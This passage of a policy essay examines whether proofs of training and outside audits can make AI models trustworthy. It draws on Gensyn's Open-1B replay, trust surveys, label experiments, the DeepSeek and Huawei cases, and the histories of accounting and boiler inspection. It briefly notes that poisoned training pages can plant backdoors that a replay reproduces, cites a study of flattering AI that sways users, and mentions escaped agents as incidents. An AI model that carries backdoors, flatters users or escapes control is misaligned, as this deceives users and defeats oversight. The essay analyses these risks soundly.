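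The paper's summary gives the slowdown as about five times, but that figure leaves out the hashes auditors need. The released run computed hashes at every step, so its slowdown of 6.7 times is the fairer figure. Gensyn expects to remove most of the extra time by computing the hashes on the graphics processors. On a single machine, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch even without hashes. The gap narrowed on six machines partly because the cluster's slow network made PyTorch less efficient, so it might not narrow as much in a data centre with a faster network.

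Gensyn chose the 8-bit format because reproducible training in 16-bit would have been even slower, but the model's prediction errors gradually drifted away from those of the 16-bit PyTorch version. Because training was slow and the budget was limited, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

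A slowdown of five to seven times would stretch a leading developer's three-month training run to 15 to 20 months, unless the developer bought several times as many chips. People could also no longer replay the training at home, because the state of a trillion-weight model would take up about 10 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Zingg and colleagues accept that the method works for models of about a billion weights but consider it too inefficient for frontier models, partly because it demands so much of the verifier.

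The published proof also covers only pre-training. A commercial model would also need proofs of its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own training material, so that text would have to be reproducible too. Every replay also depends on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as "a proprietary library". A second version written by people with no connection to Gensyn would make the results more convincing.

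Still, Open-1B is the best demonstration so far of what a proof of training could do for the example claim. Gensyn took the text from four public collections and applied only three filters of its own, none of which looked for benchmarks, and it does not promise that the data contains no test questions. But anyone can search the data, and if volunteers have replayed the whole run, anyone searching will know that no other data was used. If the search found no test questions, that would settle the literal claim for pre-training. No closed developer can offer this today, and most open ones can't either.

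### What a perfect proof leaves open

Donaghy and colleagues' audit lets people be certain which documents the model learned from. They write that it lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model, but nobody knows how to work out what a model will believe or how it will act from a collection like Open-1B's, which has about 332 million documents. If an attacker had slipped a poisoned page into one of the public sources, a perfect replay of the training would reproduce any backdoor it created.

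Developers of open models often train them on text written by other models, which adds another difficulty for auditors. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training text. Auditors could read every line without noticing anything wrong and confirm that the developer used exactly those lines. The trained model could still have inherited a fault from the model that wrote them.

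A model trained only on harmless data may still behave unsafely. For example, it may combine ordinary chemistry and engineering into dangerous advice that appears nowhere in its training data. Even with a complete proof of how a model was trained, auditors would still have to find out whether it behaves safely.

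## What users, buyers and governments have based their trust on

People began relying on AI models long before any developer could prove how it had trained one. Their grounds for trust since then test the premise that those who can refuse a model will demand outside checks. Company auditing and boiler inspection are useful comparisons because they have longer histories and people did come to expect such checks in both fields.

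### What people say in surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, so adoption figures alone are poor evidence of trust.

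Across the eight kinds of assurance in the survey, an average of 83% of respondents agreed that the assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party had the lowest figure, 74%, and the right to keep one's data out of the system had the highest, 86%. Although 74% is a large majority, respondents did not have to say whether they would turn down a useful system that lacked the assurance. KPMG, one of the world's largest auditing firms, paid for part of the research, though the university team says it worked independently.

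Gillespie and colleagues also modelled which attitudes predict trust. The strongest predictor was a combined belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate and that the organisations behind AI will use it in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. This is limited evidence that oversight builds trust. Although 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, 43% considered the rules adequate, so many must have approved of rules they did not know about. The result is also a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, and someone who feels positive about AI in general may give favourable answers throughout.

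Polling cited by Brundage and colleagues suggests that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct testing by the government. The polling doesn't show whether an independent evaluation would make them trust a model more.

### Experiments with labels

An experiment can show whether assurance causes trust, because researchers can compare people's reactions with and without it. The results so far conflict.

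In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied a Swiss label that a digital service earns by passing an audit against 35 criteria, from encryption to equal treatment of users. They surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people about hypothetical AI systems. The label raised both trust in AI and willingness to use it for low-stakes tasks, such as choosing music, and raised them more for high-stakes tasks, such as medical diagnosis. Each person judged AI both with and without the label, which may have drawn attention to the label and made the study's purpose easy to guess. In 12 separate interviews, labels seemed to ease worries about privacy more than doubts about a model's performance.

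*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, although trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This fits the idea that an audit shifts trust from the developer to the auditor, but it also means that a seal from an unknown auditor would do little to raise trust. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although seals for it were the ones they understood least.

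*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of assurance on 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance. A second got one certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars. A third got one mathematically proven to work correctly, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

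| Adviser | Average trust (scale of 1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Assurance explained only 0.3% of the variation in trust among the three AI groups, and the small differences were in the opposite direction from the one expected. The differences in investment could also easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.54). Tausch and colleagues emphasize the higher median for the verified adviser, but a second test, which compared ranks instead of averages, found no significant difference either. The one clear effect was that people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no assurance.

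The money was imaginary, and the sample may have been too small to detect a small effect. The researchers also told participants in the second group that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Few real labels include such a warning, and it may have cancelled some of the benefit of certification.

Calling AI "trustworthy" can sometimes have part of the effect of a label, even when no audit supports the claim. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that used one of the two words to describe AI in cars. People who read "trustworthy" did not judge specific situations significantly differently from those who read "reliable", but they saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

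Labels may also affect what people say more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI that flattered them. The two more serious warnings lowered stated trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and had little influence on how far the AI's advice swayed people. If positive labels work the same way, a certificate could improve how people see a model without changing how much they rely on it.

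### Track record and users' own checks

Tausch and colleagues then told half their participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust in the two groups differed by 1.25 standard deviations, far more than any label had produced. Participants had also read that market conditions were partly responsible for the result. They gave this single result far more weight than a proof, although a sound proof would be much stronger evidence of an adviser's quality.

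OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised trust before participants used an AI system to identify bacteria, but that the effect faded once they had used it. The summary is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Tausch and colleagues' conclusion that people who have used a system tend to rely on that experience instead of its label.

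Users can reasonably rely on experience to judge faults that are frequent and easy to see. Someone who has received hundreds of good translations from a model has reason to expect the next one to be good. Experience is much less reliable for judging rare failures and backdoors, which even an auditor's tests can easily miss.

Users could also check each answer themselves, but many don't. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research would accept its summaries without further checks. They also rated the system as easy to use. Fluent, confident answers may make checking feel unnecessary.

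### What buyers ask for

Business customers have more expertise than the public and more power to refuse a product. If they cared greatly about how developers train models, they would probably favour the developers that disclose the most.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores developers on what they publish. In the December 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, while the average was about 41. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI, one of the market leaders, earned only one point on the first 29 indicators, which cover data and computing power. It earned that point for explaining how website owners can block its web crawler. It got no points for disclosing the size of its training data, the computing power it used or whether any outside organisation had direct access to the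 data.

A low score leaves customers with little information to judge a model by, though it does not prove that the model cannot be audited. Customers use low-scoring models anyway. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work choose free public tools such as ChatGPT over tools their employer provides. Disclosure does not decide which models people use, since OpenAI's are more popular than IBM's even though IBM discloses more.

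This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it first appears. The most capable models are closed, as the Apertus team concedes, so a buyer might value disclosure and still choose a closed model for its capability. A fair test would offer buyers two equally good models at the same price, only one of them audited, but buyers have rarely had that choice.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that audits help buyers by verifying what sellers claim about themselves. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. Verma and colleagues state that auditability fosters trust, but they rely on earlier literature and do not measure the effect either.

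Buyers do ask for independent checks, but mostly of security and management, where standards and qualified auditors already exist. The American government has long required outside assessments of the security of cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP. Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as Anthropic did in January 2025. That standard concerns how a company runs its AI work, and a certified company could still have trained its model on test questions. For the language models that American agencies buy, a presidential order in July 2025 allowed vendors to show compliance through documents such as system prompts and test results, and told officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable.

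Some insurers refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI doesn't need to learn about its risks. A start-up called AIUC instead combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. An insurer can't tell what an audit is worth until it has enough claims to compare audited systems with unaudited ones, and this kind of insurance is too new to have produced them.

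### Chinese models and Huawei's source code

Governments have sometimes distrusted a model even when anyone could download it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks, Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's products from government use, and Italy's data protection authority moved to block its chatbot.

These decisions were largely about the app, which sends what users type to servers in China. Someone who runs the published weights on their own machines avoids that problem. Microsoft drew this distinction, offering R1 to its cloud customers but forbidding its staff to use the app, as its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025. Even where publishing the weights did not win outsiders' trust, it let them test the models. CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models that year without needing the company's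 permission.

Some distrust of the weights is also reasonable, because DeepSeek released R1 without its training data and no feasible inspection of the weights can rule out every backdoor. A government that rejects such a model because its history is unproven is acting much as the stronger versions of the argument predict. But a government may also reject a foreign model to protect its own industry or to avoid depending on a rival, and no audit would address those objections.

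The Huawei case is a longer test of what inspection can do between wary states. In 2010, the Chinese company opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment it sold to British telephone networks. These inspectors had far deeper access than most AI evaluators get. They found serious weaknesses in Huawei's engineering and struggled to confirm that the code they had inspected was the code running in the networks, the same problem that hashes and attestation are meant to solve for AI. In 2019, the board overseeing the centre said it could give only limited assurance.

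The next year, Britain ordered its networks to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G systems by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from the chips it used and made its future products harder to assess. I would not call the inspections a failure, since they gave officials accurate and unwelcome information for years, but they could not show what Huawei might do later under pressure from its own government.

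### How company accounts came to need an auditor

Many large American companies hired outside financial auditors before federal law required it, partly to reassure lenders and investors. After the 1929 stock market crash, laws passed in 1933 and 1934 made independent audits a general condition of selling shares to the public. Britain began requiring companies to have auditors in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900, after several scandals over false accounts.

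The early audits could miss serious problems even though the law required them. In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses to check that the stock existed. Auditors then made it standard practice to observe the stock and to confirm debts directly with the customers who owed them. An AI auditor who reads a developer's account of its training data without searching the files is in much the same position as Price Waterhouse.

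The best-known failure came six decades later, when Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts in separate partnerships. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents.

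Outside checks on Andersen had not worked either. The large audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and Deloitte's review of Andersen, made public weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable. Many of Andersen's clients left. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

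Andersen's collapse shows that losing its reputation can severely harm an auditor, but the risk of that loss does not always prevent an audit failure. Andersen's clients hired other firms because the law still required audits.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the power to hire the auditor, required senior executives to certify the accounts personally, and replaced audit firms' reviews of one another with inspections by a new public board. The audited company still pays the auditor, as most AI developers would under current proposals. Share prices recovered in the following years, but many other factors contributed, so the recovery is weak evidence that the reforms restored trust.

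### Boilers

Boiler inspection grew partly out of insurance. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In April 1865, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people, shortly after a hurried repair to a leaking boiler. The next year, a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured and paid for the damage if one exploded. A careless inspection could therefore cost Hartford far more than its fee. Few AI evaluators risk comparable losses if their findings are wrong.

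Only some owners bought boiler insurance, and inspectors had no common rules for judging whether a boiler was safe. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state responded with detailed rules for building and operating boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a code that many states and cities later wrote into law. Insurers' inspectors still carry out many of the legally required inspections.

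Deadly boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. Inspection helped, as did better steel, better welding and the replacement of many steam engines. But boiler inspectors had advantages that AI auditors lack. They could measure a boiler's thickness and test it under pressure, and engineers understood fairly well why boilers burst.

### Which of these conditions exist for AI

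In both industries, four conditions together made outside checks hard to avoid. AI has parts of each.

| Condition | Company accounts | Boilers | Leading AI models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Listed companies must have an audit | Many states and cities require inspection | Illinois will require audits from 2028; there is no federal duty |
| Liability | Investors can sue companies and auditors | The insurer pays if a boiler explodes | California's case against OpenAI is undecided; some policies exclude AI |
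| Shared standard | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | An engineering code with numerical limits | Mostly developers' own safety frameworks |
| Repeated failures | Frauds that cost investors their savings | Explosions that killed workers and passengers | Escaped agents and other incidents, mostly without visible victims |

The lack of a shared standard looks like the most serious gap. A law can quickly create a duty to hire an auditor, but nobody has agreed on what the auditor should test for in an AI model, whereas boiler inspectors had a safe pressure to check. Failures in AI models can also be harder to notice than a boiler explosion. A customer who buys a model with an inflated benchmark score may never learn that the score is wrong.

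Liability can also partly replace audits. A business that knows it will be compensated for a model's mistakes has less reason to ask how the developer trained the model. This works only when the developer or its insurer can pay for the loss, as with a wrong invoice or faulty code. Supporters of frontier audits worry most about catastrophes that would bankrupt both.

State approval requires even less of buyers, who need to know only that officials have approved the product. Airline passengers and hospital patients rely on it, and this is reasonable because aviation and medicines regulators publish much of what they require and have long records that others can examine. But an American company can't learn much from a classified test of a new AI model, and a Chinese service can pass its security assessment largely because it censors well. In both cases, the buyer has to hope that officials checked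 for the faults the buyer is worried about.
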